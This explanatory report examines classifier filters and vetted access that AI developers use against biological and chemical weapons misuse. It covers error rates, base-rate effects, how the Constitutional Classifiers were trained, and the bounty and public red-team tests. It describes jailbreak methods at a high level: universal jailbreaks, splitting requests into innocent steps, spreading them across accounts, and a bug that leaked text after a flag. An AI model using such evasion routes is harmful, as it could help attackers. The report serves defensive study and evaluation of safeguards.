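# Classifiers and vetted access as controls on biological and chemical uses of AI models

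## What the controls cover and how their errors are counted

Companies that build large AI models use filters to keep people from getting help with biological and chemical weapons. The filters are themselves AI models, usually smaller than the main model. They are usually called classifiers because each one reads a request, an answer or both and scores how likely the content is to belong to a restricted category. If the score is high enough, the system withholds the answer or hands the request to a less capable model, a step that users see as a "fallback". Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, added such classifiers to a commercial model in May 2025. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, describes its own detection, monitoring and enforcement systems in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*.

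The controls respond to concern about uplift, the extra ability a person gains from a model beyond what books, search engines and colleagues would give. How much uplift current models provide is disputed. It is clearer that the filters can block legitimate research, because a scientist who studies a dangerous pathogen asks many of the same questions as someone planning to spread it. Developers therefore keep adjusting the filters and exempt some users after checking who they are.

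### Harmless and harmful requests look alike

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two examples that show why it is hard to judge requests by their content alone. Scientists making a live vaccine must grow the pathogen it protects against. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated toxic components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Someone who saw only the written requests, without knowing who sent them, could easily mistake either project for an attempt to make a poison or a weapon. Knowledge that can serve both beneficial and harmful ends is called dual-use.

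Anthropic warns that sophisticated attackers know dangerous work can look like legitimate work, and that they disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research. A classifier works only from the text. It can't check the laboratory, the employer or the safety committee's approval, which often distinguish a vaccine developer from an attacker. So wherever an AI developer draws the line between allowed and blocked content, the classifier will block some honest users and may let a careful attacker through.

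Chemistry has the same problem of look-alike requests, but how much a filter can achieve depends on the type of weapon. Zarka (2026), in *Revolution or Evolution*, writes that nuclear, biological and chemical weapons have traditionally required physical materials and equipment, specialised facilities, and human expertise. A language model mainly supplies expertise, so restricting the model matters most where expertise is what an attacker lacks. For this reason, Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 narrowed its analysis from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons to the first two. The company argues that knowledge can greatly speed up the development of chemical and biological weapons, while radiological and nuclear weapons are limited by access to materials.

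Materials are an obstacle for chemical weapons as well. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The Sarin shortcut* (2025), making a nerve agent has traditionally been the hard part because governments restrict the ingredients. The article's main claim is that AI tools are weakening this barrier, although it describes the resulting increase in the chance of an attack as marginal but still consequential. Limits on quantity do less to stop someone who has obtained a small sample of a pathogen, because pathogens multiply.

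International law is also more developed for chemical weapons than for biological ones. Almost every state has joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, and a standing body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, enforces it. The United States destroyed the last declared chemical weapon in July 2023, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Chemical & Biological Weapons and Artificial Intelligence*. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons but created no comparable inspectorate.

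Anthropic gives priority to pathogens with pandemic potential because a single release could be catastrophic, even if attempts are rare. It expects that a chemical campaign would need many smaller attacks to do similar damage, which would give the authorities chances to notice before the toll became catastrophic. An article in TIME argues that safeguards that react only to the most apocalyptic cases will miss chemical and explosive attacks, which are more probable. They would also miss an early warning, since a person experimenting with a chemical attack today may be rehearsing for a biological one. Anthropic gives more weight to the size of the worst outcome and the article to the frequency of lesser ones, but Anthropic's argument does not really answer the point about warning signs. Anthropic's priorities nonetheless shaped its filters. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025)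 notes that the company's first production classifiers covered only biological weapons, with an extension to some other CBRN threats under evaluation. As a result, most of the published evidence on errors is about biology.

### Where a developer can act

Developers can intervene at several points, some of them before a user enters a prompt. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, catalogues these interventions and their weaknesses in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025).

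The earliest control a developer can apply is to remove documents on topics such as weaponisation from the training data. But knowledge of pathogens also supports vaccine work, and a model may infer the missing information from the harmless material that remains.

The next control is training the finished model to refuse harmful requests. The developer trains it on examples of refusals and of helpful, harmless answers, and then rewards the answers that human raters prefer. All the Forum's member companies name this method in their safety frameworks. It changes how the model behaves without removing the information stored in it, so further training can undo the method, and a jailbreak, which is a request worded to avoid triggering a refusal, can get round it.

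Input and output filters are a separate layer that runs during the conversation. Because the classifier is a different model from the one that answers, it may still block the answer after a successful jailbreak of the main model. But an attacker can split a project into steps that each look innocent, or spread the steps over several accounts. The Frontier Model Forum also lists a high rate of wrongly blocked scientific questions as a weakness of such filters, and notes that custom-trained classifiers slow down responses.

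In offline monitoring, the developer reviews logs after the conversation. This review can use slower and stronger models than a live filter, and it can detect a pattern across weeks even when no single message looked alarming, but it comes too late to stop the answer. In 2025, Anthropic planned to use it to find jailbreaks and to measure how often its live classifiers blocked legitimate work. By February 2026, the company had given it less weight because it found the results hard to act on.

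Log review can lead to a warning to the account holder, an account ban, or a report to the authorities. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes operations, including biological misuse, that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The company says it shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners where appropriate.

The remaining option is to verify users' identity and purpose, then loosen the filters for those who pass. The Forum's July 2025 list marked user verification as experimental or proposed, though Anthropic had already begun exempting vetted customers from certain classifier actions. A year later, access by type of user had become part of how the company released its models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 presents them as one model in two configurations, with Fable 5.1 for general use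 carrying extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Identity checks supply some of the context that a classifier lacks, but they burden legitimate users, and credentials can be hard to verify reliably.

The argument for combining these measures is that each fails in a different way, so one may stop a harmful request that another misses. This holds only to the extent that their failures are independent. Extra layers let fewer attacks through, but they also tend to block more honest requests, because each layer makes its own mistakes.

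### Two kinds of error and the threshold between them

A classifier can go wrong in two ways. A false positive is a harmless request that it flags. A false negative is a restricted request that it misses. Three ratios describe how often these happen:

- **Recall** is the share of restricted requests that the classifier catches: true positives ÷ (true positives + false negatives).
- **The false-positive rate** is the share of harmless requests that it flags: false positives ÷ all harmless requests.
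- **Precision** is the share of flags that are correct: true positives ÷ (true positives + false positives).

The classifier produces a score, and the developer sets the decision threshold, which is how high the score must be before the system acts. Lowering the threshold catches more restricted requests but also flags more harmless ones, and raising it does the reverse. Changing the threshold therefore cannot reduce both errors at once. Reducing both requires a classifier whose scores better separate restricted requests from harmless ones.

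The following numbers are invented. Suppose that people hold 1,000,000 conversations about biology with a model, and that 10 of them are malicious.

| Setting | Malicious conversations caught, of 10 | Harmless conversations flagged, of 999,990 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low threshold (recall 99%, false-positive rate 3%) | 9.9 | about 30,000 | 0.03% |
| Middle threshold (95%, 0.5%) | 9.5 | about 5,000 | 0.2% |
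| High threshold (70%, 0.05%) | 7 | about 500 | 1.4% |
| Better classifier (95%, 0.05%) | 9.5 | about 500 | 1.9% |

The first three rows show the same classifier at different thresholds. Moving from the middle threshold to the high one flags about 4,500 fewer harmless conversations and lets through 2.5 more malicious ones, on average. Whether that is a good trade depends on how bad a missed attack would be, which can't be determined from statistics about the classifier. Anthropic chose a broad filter for Claude Fable 5 because it judged that misuse could be catastrophic. As a safety margin, it deliberately had the filter block some content that is very probably harmless.

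Retraining a classifier to stop more attacks can also make it flag more harmless questions. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a test in which the company trained a classifier on variations of known jailbreaks. The success rate of later attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%, but false positives on a set of graduate-level biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. The company thought that training on more examples of harmless advanced biology would probably correct this increase.

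All of these ratios depend on what counts as restricted. The invented example sorts conversations by the user's purpose, but developers mostly sort by content, since that is what they have. Anthropic defines a false positive as a classifier firing on "out-of-scope content", and it treats dual-use research in fields such as virology as in scope for Fable 5. Blocking a virologist with a legitimate purpose is therefore an error if conversations are sorted by purpose, but not under Anthropic's definition. A classifier can have a low false-positive rate by content and still block many legitimate scientists.

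Test sets raise the same difficulty. In its 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic blocked 64.6% of questions in a set built as a stand-in for knowledge useful in weapons and 72.3% in a set on practical virology, and it counted these blocks as evidence of coverage. It counted blocked questions from the general biology set as false positives. Both choices are reasonable, but they mean that blocking an expert-level exam question counts as a success or an error depending on which set it came from. The company also said it did not expect to block everything in the two coverage sets, because their makers had left out the most hazardous questions. Neither percentage therefore measures recall against real attackers, which nobody can observe directly because the attacks a filter misses leave no flag.

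### Why a flag is weak evidence against a user

The last column of the table shows that only about 0.2% of flags are correct at the middle threshold, even though the classifier performs well by ordinary standards. It catches 95% of malicious conversations and flags only one harmless conversation in 200, but there are so many harmless conversations that it raises about 5,000 false alarms against 9.5 true ones. Cutting the false-positive rate to a tenth, with recall unchanged, would raise the share of correct flags to only about 1.9%. Catching all 10 malicious conversations at the original false-positive rate would leave that share at about 0.2%. For half the flags to be correct at 95% recall, the classifier could flag only about one harmless conversation in 105,000.

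Before any flag, the odds that a given conversation is malicious are 10 to 999,990, or roughly 1 to 100,000. The middle setting flags 95% of malicious conversations and 0.5% of harmless ones, so a flag multiplies the odds by 190. That is strong evidence, but malicious conversations are so rare that the odds after a flag are still only about 1 to 526.

Computer security researchers faced this problem long before AI developers did. Intrusion-detection systems watch a network for break-ins, which are rare compared with ordinary use. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson showed that, on reasonable assumptions, the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor in their usefulness. The base-rate fallacy is judging an alarm by the quality of the detector while ignoring how rare the event is. Lecture slides in the University of Texas at Austin's *Intrusion Detection*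 give a milder example, in which 1% of traffic is an attack and the detector is right 90% of the time, so about 92% of its alarms are false. Attacks are a thousand times rarer in the invented biology example.

A developer's response to a flag should depend on how much it would harm the user. Having a weaker model answer one request is an annoyance, but closing the account is more serious. At the middle threshold, banning users after a single flag would remove about 526 innocent users for every malicious one, if each conversation came from a different person. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* draws the same conclusion for networks, where acting on every signal is costly because most are false, while ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. It proposes policies that include a waiting time.

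Waiting for more evidence works well when the new evidence is independent of the old. A second, independent test of the same quality would raise the chance that a flagged user is malicious from 0.2% to about 27%. But a second flag from the same classifier is usually not independent. A virologist who triggers the classifier once will trigger it again for the same innocent reason, so a long record of flags may reflect only the person's job.

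For eleven months, Anthropic's blocking classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors converse with its models and rate them, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), which drew on the company's August 2026 risk report. Anthropic later had a model search the roughly 133 million exchanges for harmful biological content, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the others came from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to defeat the safeguards. Staff read the 62 and found a handful of conversations with possible dual-use content but no clearly concerning misuse.

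The search produced well over a thousand flags but no confirmed attackers. Many of the flags were presumably right about the content, since red-teamers write harmful requests for a living, but they gave the company no information about intent. The case illustrates how little a flag proves, though contractors are not representative of the public. The search could also have missed an attacker, so it doesn't establish that nobody misused the access.

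### Three rates that are easy to confuse

Statements about how much a filter blocks can refer to quite different quantities. Suppose that the million invented biology conversations are part of a total of 100 million on all subjects, and that the classifier, at the middle threshold, blocks nothing outside biology. It then blocks about 0.005% of all traffic and 0.5% of harmless biology requests, and 99.8% of its blocks are mistaken. For the same filter on the same day, a company that wants to reassure its customers can accurately quote the 0.005%, and a critic can accurately quote the 99.8%.

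Tests of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched with almost all biology queries blocked, gave widely different figures. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis saw the model fall back to a weaker one on roughly 8% of the tasks in its general index, most of them science questions. Another firm, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. The first figure resembles the share of all traffic that is blocked, though test tasks differ from what ordinary users send. The second is closer to the share of harmless requests blocked within a field. An outside tester can estimate both by sending questions and counting the refusals, but can't work out the share of blocks that were mistaken, because that requires the developer's logs and a judgement about the purpose of each person blocked.

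A percentage change can also mislead. Anthropic announced in August 2026 that an update had cut Fable 5's biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its own testing. That figure measures the drop in the number of blocks, not the share of the remaining blocks that are mistakes. In the invented example, an 85% cut would leave about 750 of the 5,009 flags. Even if every flag removed had been false, nearly 99% of the rest would still be mistakes.

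## From trained refusals to separate classifiers (to February 2025)

Before 2025, Anthropic relied mainly on training Claude itself to refuse dangerous requests. There was already good evidence that such training was unreliable. AISI, the British government's institute for testing AI models, examined publicly available models in April 2024 and found that even basic jailbreaks could defeat their built-in safeguards.

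One remedy is to collect the attacks that succeed and train the model to refuse those as well. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, report that when Anthropic tried this, the model learned to refuse in the settings it had trained on but did not reliably do so in others. They also noted that unlearning, which tries to delete hazardous knowledge from a finished model, often leaves some behind. They therefore used separate classifiers, which a developer can retrain without changing the main model when a weakness appears. Such filters already existed, including one that covered only bomb-making. Sharma and colleagues wanted to know whether they could withstand sustained attack without becoming unacceptable to customers.

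Anthropic compared refusal training with classifiers by replaying a 10% sample of the prompts that paid testers had written to break its system. A version of Claude without refusal training gave a harmful answer to about 16% of these prompts. Refusal training lowered the figure only to about 14%. Adding a classifier that screened requests lowered it to 2%, and a second classifier that screened answers lowered it to 0.5%. The starting figure is low, probably because the testers had changed the meaning of many questions to get them past the filters. Even so, the classifiers clearly accounted for most of the reduction.

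### Why universal jailbreaks were the target

Sharma and colleagues were most concerned about people without scientific training who might use a model in place of an expert. Such people would need detailed instructions for many different steps and couldn't tell a correct answer from a wrong one, so a trick that extracts one answer would not help them much. The greater danger was a universal jailbreak, a single method that reliably gets detailed answers to the vast majority of dangerous questions in a field, which effectively removes the model's safeguards for anyone who has it.

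Sharma and colleagues illustrate the point with a simplified calculation in which making a weapon takes 50 steps, all of which must succeed. A person has a 95% chance of completing each step with detailed instructions and a 50% chance with half the detail. An unguarded model always gives full detail, so the chance of completing all 50 steps is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 1 in 13. Based on the results of their most successful tester, Sharma and colleagues assumed that a guarded model would give full detail 60% of the time and half the detail otherwise. The average chance per step is then 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77, and the chance of completing all 50 is about 1 in 470,000, which is about 36,000 times lower. They sampled outcomes instead of multiplying averages, and give a median reduction of about 100,000 times.

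The result depends heavily on the number of steps. For a process with five steps, the same assumptions reduce the chance of success by less than a factor of three. The calculation also assumes that the attacker gets no second chances, although Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that a real person could often recover from a bad answer by asking again. They present the model as an illustration. It supports the general idea that partial help is worth much less in a long process, but I would not rely on the size of the reduction.

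### Training data from written rules

The method starts with a set of rules in plain English, which Anthropic calls a constitution. It lists restricted and permitted content. In Anthropic's example, recipes for mustard are allowed but recipes for mustard gas are not.

The constitution that Sharma and colleagues published deals with chemical weapons. It restricts conversations about acquiring, producing, formulating or delivering any Schedule 1 chemical, the most tightly controlled category in the Chemical Weapons Convention. It also restricts help with evading the controls on Schedule 1 and Schedule 2 chemicals. It permits conversations about subjects such as common medicines, household cleaners, water purification and school laboratory work.

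The permitted part also includes harmful subjects unrelated to chemistry, such as phishing and counterfeiting, because this classifier was meant to catch only chemical-weapons content. These examples trained it not to flag everything that sounded criminal.

A classifier needs many labelled examples, and Anthropic had a language model write them. It used a "helpful-only" model, which it had trained to assist users but had not trained to refuse. This model wrote requests covering every category in the constitution, then wrote harmful and harmless answers to them. A second model removed any refusals, because refusals labelled as harmful answers would train the classifier to treat refusals as harmful.

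Anthropic then augmented the examples by making altered copies of them. It translated them into other languages, paraphrased them, varied the standing instructions that came before them and rewrote them in the style of known jailbreaks. These alterations keep the meaning, so each copy keeps its label. They are meant to help the classifier recognise a subject however someone phrases it. In the paper's experiments, classifiers trained with more kinds of alteration generally caught more attacks at the same rate of false positives.

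For the prototype, Sharma and colleagues also had a model invent new attacks, which they balanced with harmless questions about dangerous topics, such as whether international law bans chemical weapons. Together these made up less than 2% of the training examples. They had to be chosen carefully because attacks that failed to get an answer to the original question made the classifier worse. The later version left out both kinds of example because the developers had trouble writing harmless questions that weren't too close to the restricted categories.

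Finally, Anthropic added harmless requests and answers to show the classifier what normal use looks like. It collected these from contractors, not from customers' conversations.

The list of permitted content improved security as well as convenience. Sharma and colleagues trained one set of classifiers without the examples generated from that list, while keeping the general pool of harmless text. Including the examples improved robustness by over 40%. Harmless examples help to catch attacks because the researchers set the decision threshold to keep false positives below a fixed limit. A classifier that can tell household chemistry from weapons chemistry stays within that limit at a lower threshold, and so catches more attacks.

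The rules are ordinary text, so a developer can change what the filter blocks by rewriting them, generating new examples and retraining. In early experiments, listing as permitted the categories that a previous classifier had wrongly blocked reduced false positives. Anthropic still used this method in August 2026, when it rewrote the constitution for its biology classifier.

### Screening the request and the answer

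The first system used two classifiers, both language models that Anthropic had trained further for this purpose. The input classifier processed the user's whole request. The system placed the request in a template containing a question about whether the content was harmful, and the classifier's score was the probability it assigned to "harmful" as the next word.

Classifying outputs was harder because chatbots show an answer while they are still writing it. Checking only the finished answer would mean either making every user wait or catching harmful text after it had been displayed. The output classifier therefore used the text written so far to estimate how likely the complete answer was to be harmful, and updated this score after each token (a word or a piece of one). If a score crossed the threshold, the system stopped the answer.

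The training examples carried only one label each, y, which was 1 if the whole answer was harmful and 0 if it was harmless. If s₁, s₂ and so on are the classifier's scores after each token, its prediction at token t during training was

pₜ = (1 − ω) × sₜ + ω × max(s₁, …, sₜ)

The weight ω started at 0 and rose steadily to 1 over the first three-quarters of training. The quantity that training tried to minimise was

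loss = λ × (next-token loss) + Σₜ (cross-entropy between y and pₜ)

Cross-entropy is a penalty that grows as the prediction moves away from the correct label. The sum includes this penalty for every token, so the classifier learns to recognise a harmful answer early. The next-token term, weighted by λ, continues to train the model on ordinary language prediction, which helps prevent it from fitting the training examples too closely.

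The maximum is included because the system does not resume an answer after stopping it. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the scores for a harmless answer run 0.1, 0.8, 0.2. The system stops at the second token, even though the third score is low. With ω at 1, the prediction remains at 0.8 after the spike, so training penalizes the spike at every later token and the classifier learns to avoid such spikes. Training this way from the start would be unstable, since the classifier would learn only from the highest-scoring token. With ω at 0, it learns from every token, so the researchers began there.

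In the paper's tests, the template method was more accurate at judging answers too, but Anthropic chose the token-by-token design because it simplified showing answers as they were generated.

A user may also have seen harmful text before a classifier stops an answer partway. Sharma and colleagues checked this on 10,000 answers that attacks had produced, of which the system blocked 96.7%. For each answer that the output classifier had stopped, they had a language model judge the part the user would have seen. The model found that part harmful in 117 cases, or 1.17% of all the attempts.

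### The human test of the prototype

To test a prototype, Anthropic worked with HackerOne, a company that runs programmes that reward outsiders for finding security flaws. It invited 405 of 800 applicants, including academics, experienced red-teamers and some motivated newcomers. It counted 183 as active, meaning they sent at least 15 requests and triggered the classifiers at least three times. Over two months, participants tried to get answers to ten questions about CBRN weapons, with rewards of up to $15,000 per report. Anthropic paid $95,000 in total.

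The company usually describes the effort as over 3,000 hours, which is a cautious figure. Sharma and colleagues estimate the total at 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. They based this estimate on usage logs and adjusted it to match the hours participants reported, which may have been too high.

Nobody found a universal jailbreak, which the researchers defined as one that produced passing answers to all ten questions. To grade the answers, they collected several answers to each question from a helpful-only model and had a language model turn them into a checklist of key points. A participant's answer passed if it scored at least half as high on the checklist as the average helpful-only answer.

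None of the 113 submitted reports did so, although nine succeeded on more than six questions. Sharma and colleagues also applied a stricter standard, which required about as much detail as an unguarded model would give. By that standard, the best report answered five questions, and the most successful participant answered six across all their reports.

The requirement to answer all ten questions is stricter than the paper's own definition of a universal jailbreak, which requires answers to the "vast majority" of queries in a field. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the paper on Anthropic's second system, requires only a majority. By that definition, the nine reports might count as universal jailbreaks at the half-detail level. "No universal jailbreak" is therefore an accurate report of the test, but it depends a good deal on the threshold the researchers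 chose.

Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, objected to the goal because he thought a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal concerning gaps. Whether those gaps matter depends on the attacker. Someone who needs the model's help at all 50 steps of a process gains little from a method that often fails, but a partial jailbreak could be enough for a trained chemist who is stuck on only two steps. Anthropic designed its test around the first kind of attacker.

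The test was in some ways harder on the filter than real use would be. Participants knew how the system worked, and for most of the programme they learned which of their answers had passed and could then try once more. A real attacker without expertise would struggle to tell a good answer from a bad one. The test was also easier in some ways, because rewards depended on reaching half the detail, which gave participants little reason to look for anything more powerful, and because they attacked only a chatbot with a fixed list of questions.

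The scoring was also unreliable. Sharma and colleagues found that many high-scoring answers were long or general texts that matched the checklist without giving much usable help. They took this as a sign that the true results were better than the scores suggested. That is plausible, but they also acknowledge that the checklist could err in both directions.

One report at first seemed to contain a universal jailbreak because a software error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. The researchers excluded it because the classifier itself had worked. A real attacker could still exploit such an error, and Sharma and colleagues sensibly concluded that testers should attack the whole system as well as the classifier.

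The prototype's most serious limitation is that it would have blocked about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public chat service. A filter that blocks everything can't be jailbroken, so robustness means little unless the refusal rate is also known. The 3,000 hours of testing showed that a very strict filter could withstand jailbreak attempts, but not whether one practical enough for people to use could do the same.

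### The later version and its costs

Anthropic then built a version that it hoped would be practical. It expanded the list of permitted content, recalibrated the thresholds, used more kinds of augmentation and based the classifiers on a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. This version covered only chemical weapons. The results are now mainly of historical interest because Anthropic has replaced the system.

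Anthropic tested its classifiers with 10,000 synthetic attacks aimed at ten questions about chemical weapons. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the company's online summary of the research, 86% succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet without classifiers and 4.4% with them. The researchers had first discarded prompts that failed even against a helpful-only model, so the 86% is not the success rate of attacks in daily use. The set included 5,681 attempts built with techniques absent from the augmented training data, which made it a fairer test of unfamiliar attacks. But a program generated all the attacks, and it did not adapt them to the classifiers' responses as a determined person would.

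On a sample of real traffic, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of computation by an estimated 23.7%. Sharma and colleagues based the cost estimate on the prices Anthropic charged for its models and the length of typical conversations. The average input, including everything earlier in the conversation, was about 19,300 tokens long, and the average answer was about 600. Both classifiers were the same size and had to read their text in full, so the input classifier accounted for about 97% of the added cost.

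Anthropic described the rise in refusals as not statistically significant. It had measured the rise on a random sample of 5,000 conversations, in which 0.38 percentage points is 19 extra refusals. The number of refusals varies by chance from sample to sample, and by convention a difference is statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. If the unguarded model refused 2% of conversations (an invented figure), or about 100 in every 5,000, two separate samples of 5,000 would differ by 19 or more refusals about one time in six, even if nothing had changed. A difference of 19 would therefore be weak evidence that the classifiers had any effect on refusals.

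The filter probably increased refusals at least slightly, because a filter placed on top of a model can only add to the model's refusals. The sample was too small to measure such a small change precisely. If the measured rate is right, the filter would add 3,800 refusals in every million conversations.

The 0.38 figure is also a share of all traffic, so it doesn't show how unevenly the refusals fall. Suppose that 50 of the 5,000 conversations were about the field that the filter covers, and that all 19 extra refusals were among them. The filter would then have blocked 38% of the conversations in that field, a hundred times the average.

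Sharma and colleagues published separate figures for chemistry, and these rise steeply with the difficulty of the questions:

| Material tested | Effect of the classifiers |
|---|---|
| All Claude.ai traffic | 0.38 percentage points more refusals |
| Users' chemistry conversations, from a public collection | 3.4 percentage points more refusals |
| Chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam | 1.50% false positives |
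| Chemistry questions from GPQA, a graduate-level science exam | 26.05% false positives |

The filter flagged about a quarter of the graduate-level GPQA questions, all of which the researchers counted as harmless. Exam questions represent a chemist's daily work poorly, but a professional's questions are probably closer to GPQA than to the average conversation on Claude.ai.

These figures do not measure the effect on biologists, because this version did not cover biological weapons, but an average over all traffic would hide a biology filter's burden on them in the same way. Wider coverage may also produce more false positives. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the prototype's broader CBRN constitution, false positives on Claude.ai traffic came to about 1.74%. That is more than four times the 0.38-point increase in refusals that people usually quote, which comes from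 the chemical-weapons version.

Sharma and colleagues were optimistic that errors on difficult questions could be reduced. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these errors while catching the same share of attacks, which suggests that the smaller ones were not capable enough at chemistry. A larger classifier can solve only part of the problem, because it still cannot identify who is asking a dual-use question.

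### The public challenge and the first system's replacement

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to try to make a version of the system answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Four participants succeeded on all eight, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak. The company pointed out that an automated grader gave participants instant feedback. It also said that it had left the classifiers unchanged during the week, whereas it could have patched them in normal service.

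Later testing gave similar results. Cunningham and colleagues had red-teamers attack a system with the same two-classifier design, this time with thresholds at which it refused only 0.1% of a public sample of conversations. The red-teamers sent 695,000 queries and found 13 serious weaknesses, defined as attacks that succeeded on more than five of eight questions. Four of the 13 worked on all eight, drawing answers half as detailed as an unguarded model's. The red-teamers reported that these four took an average of 27 hours to find. This test used different questions and a different main model from the prototype's, so the results are only roughly comparable. Still, much of the prototype's strength seems to have come from how readily it refused.

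Anthropic's view of the first system's extra refusals and computation also changed. In early 2025, Sharma and colleagues considered them compatible with practical use. A year later, Cunningham and colleagues, some of whom had worked on that system, wrote that both had "limited the deployment viability" of it. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the second generation refuses 0.05% of harmless queries and adds about 1% to the computation required.

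## Classifiers go into service at several developers (May to August 2025)

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first commercial model with the new classifiers. The classifiers were part of a larger set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Much of the rest of ASL-3 protects the model's weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned, because anyone who stole them could run the model without the classifiers.

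Anthropic uses its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules it wrote for itself, to decide when a model needs such a package. A model reaches the policy's CBRN-3 threshold if it can significantly help people with basic scientific or technical training to obtain, make or deploy CBRN weapons. Every earlier Claude model had run under ASL-2, which relied on training models to refuse requests for help with such weapons.

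### Activation before the evidence was complete

Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 crossed the threshold. Its previous top model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was far enough below the threshold not to need the stronger protections, but it had improved somewhat on tasks that stand in for biological weapons work. Anthropic then decided to apply the protections to its next top model whether or not it needed them, so that they would be ready before they became necessary and the company could start finding their faults. Opus 4 did clearly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on some of the same tasks, and some outside red-teamers reported that it was qualitatively different from any model they had tested. Anthropic was still evaluating Opus 4 at launch and kept the option of removing the protections later.

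Anthropic described the decision as erring on the side of caution, which slightly understates how strongly its own policy supported it. The policy requires the higher standard if a model reaches a threshold or if the company has not yet determined that the model is sufficiently far below it. Anthropic could not rule out the need for ASL-3, so on a plain reading the policy already pointed to activation.

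The policy also requires protections that make the company "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" a model. Anthropic interpreted this as a requirement to identify the most likely routes by which a model could help someone acquire a weapon and put significant obstacles in them. It set no numerical target because it thought nobody could quantify the risk from real-world statistics. It acknowledged that others might read the standard as requiring protection against every route, or perfect protection against the main ones, but rejected both readings as out of proportion to the benefit.

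That is a reasonable position, since no known filter would pass the stricter tests. But Anthropic wrote the standard, chose how to interpret it and judged its own compliance. It also kept the details of its weapons scenarios private, in case publishing them encouraged someone to try, so outsiders can follow the argument but can't check the scenarios it depends on.

### Why sustained help was the main concern

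Anthropic consulted biosecurity specialists, including staff at the consultancy Deloitte and at SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks. It concluded from these discussions that making a weapon takes a great deal of knowledge and skill, often fails, and usually has one or more bottlenecks. A non-expert would therefore need to ask the model dozens of questions over weeks or months.

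Refusal training would stop most of those questions unless the person had a universal jailbreak. Anthropic worried most about universal jailbreaks that anyone could find by searching the web and that did little to reduce the detail or accuracy of the model's answers. Such jailbreaks were already easy to find for most models that relied on refusal training alone.

By the same reasoning, Anthropic did not design ASL-3 to stop jailbreaks that work on only some questions, or to stop someone from learning a single, commonly available fact, such as the chemical formula of sarin, though the filters may block that question anyway. State weapons programmes are also largely outside the design, because they have trained scientists and the threshold concerns people with basic training, and because Anthropic built its defences against theft mainly to stop sophisticated non-state attackers.

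The threshold covers four kinds of weapon, but the classifiers on Opus 4 covered only biological weapons. For chemical weapons, Anthropic relied on refusal training and monitoring, even though the version of the classifiers it had opened to public attack three months earlier was a chemical-weapons filter. OpenAI made a similar choice when it tested its own models that summer. It used biological tests to stand for both biological and chemical risks, because it reasoned that a biological attack could do more damage than a chemical one.

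### Where the argument is weakest

Anthropic expected that a highly effective public jailbreak would be available on no more than one day in five to ten. Over a 60-day project, that could mean six to twelve days of access, and a person can ask dozens of questions in one afternoon. Interruptions in access therefore protect the public only if an attacker can't ask everything at once. This is plausible in laboratory work, because many questions arise only after an experiment has failed.

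The assumption that a non-expert would need to consult the model many times is less plausible for planning. Anthropic acknowledged that a non-expert might quickly get a much better plan from the model and then carry it out without further help. The company considered this less likely than a long series of consultations and provisionally left such cases out of its main analysis. It argued that the classifiers would reduce this risk too, but accepted that they gave weaker protection where a little guidance was enough and against routes to a weapon that it had not studied.

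In one experiment, Anthropic asked 24 people with scientific or technical backgrounds, but no experience in biology, to write a detailed plan for acquiring an infectious virus. They had up to 16 hours over two or three days. Eight could use only internet search, eight had a model without safeguards, and eight had a model with safeguards plus a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak to it. The group with the model without safeguards scored significantly higher than the other two. The group with the jailbreak did about as well as the group with internet search, even though Anthropic had given it an extra day because of technical problems.

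Anthropic concluded that this jailbreak had badly degraded the model's answers, but warned against assuming that other jailbreaks would do the same. The trial supports that conclusion, but it had eight people in each group and could easily have missed a modest benefit.

The unguarded group gained a clear advantage in no more than 16 hours, which suggests that even brief access can improve a plan. Producing a virus takes much more than a plan, but the result is evidence against treating short periods of access as a minor concern, particularly if a future jailbreak degrades the answers less.

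The evidence about the filter itself was also indirect, because people had spent thousands of hours attacking Anthropic's earlier classifiers, not the ones it put into service. Anthropic cautioned that the new classifiers might be easier to break because they were smaller and meant to produce fewer false positives.

Its automated tests gave better results. The new system blocked 98.3% of a set of attacks that testers had written against the prototype, compared with 93.1% for the prototype. The new system also blocked 99.7% of about 10,000 prompts made by applying known jailbreaks to 25 harmful biology questions.

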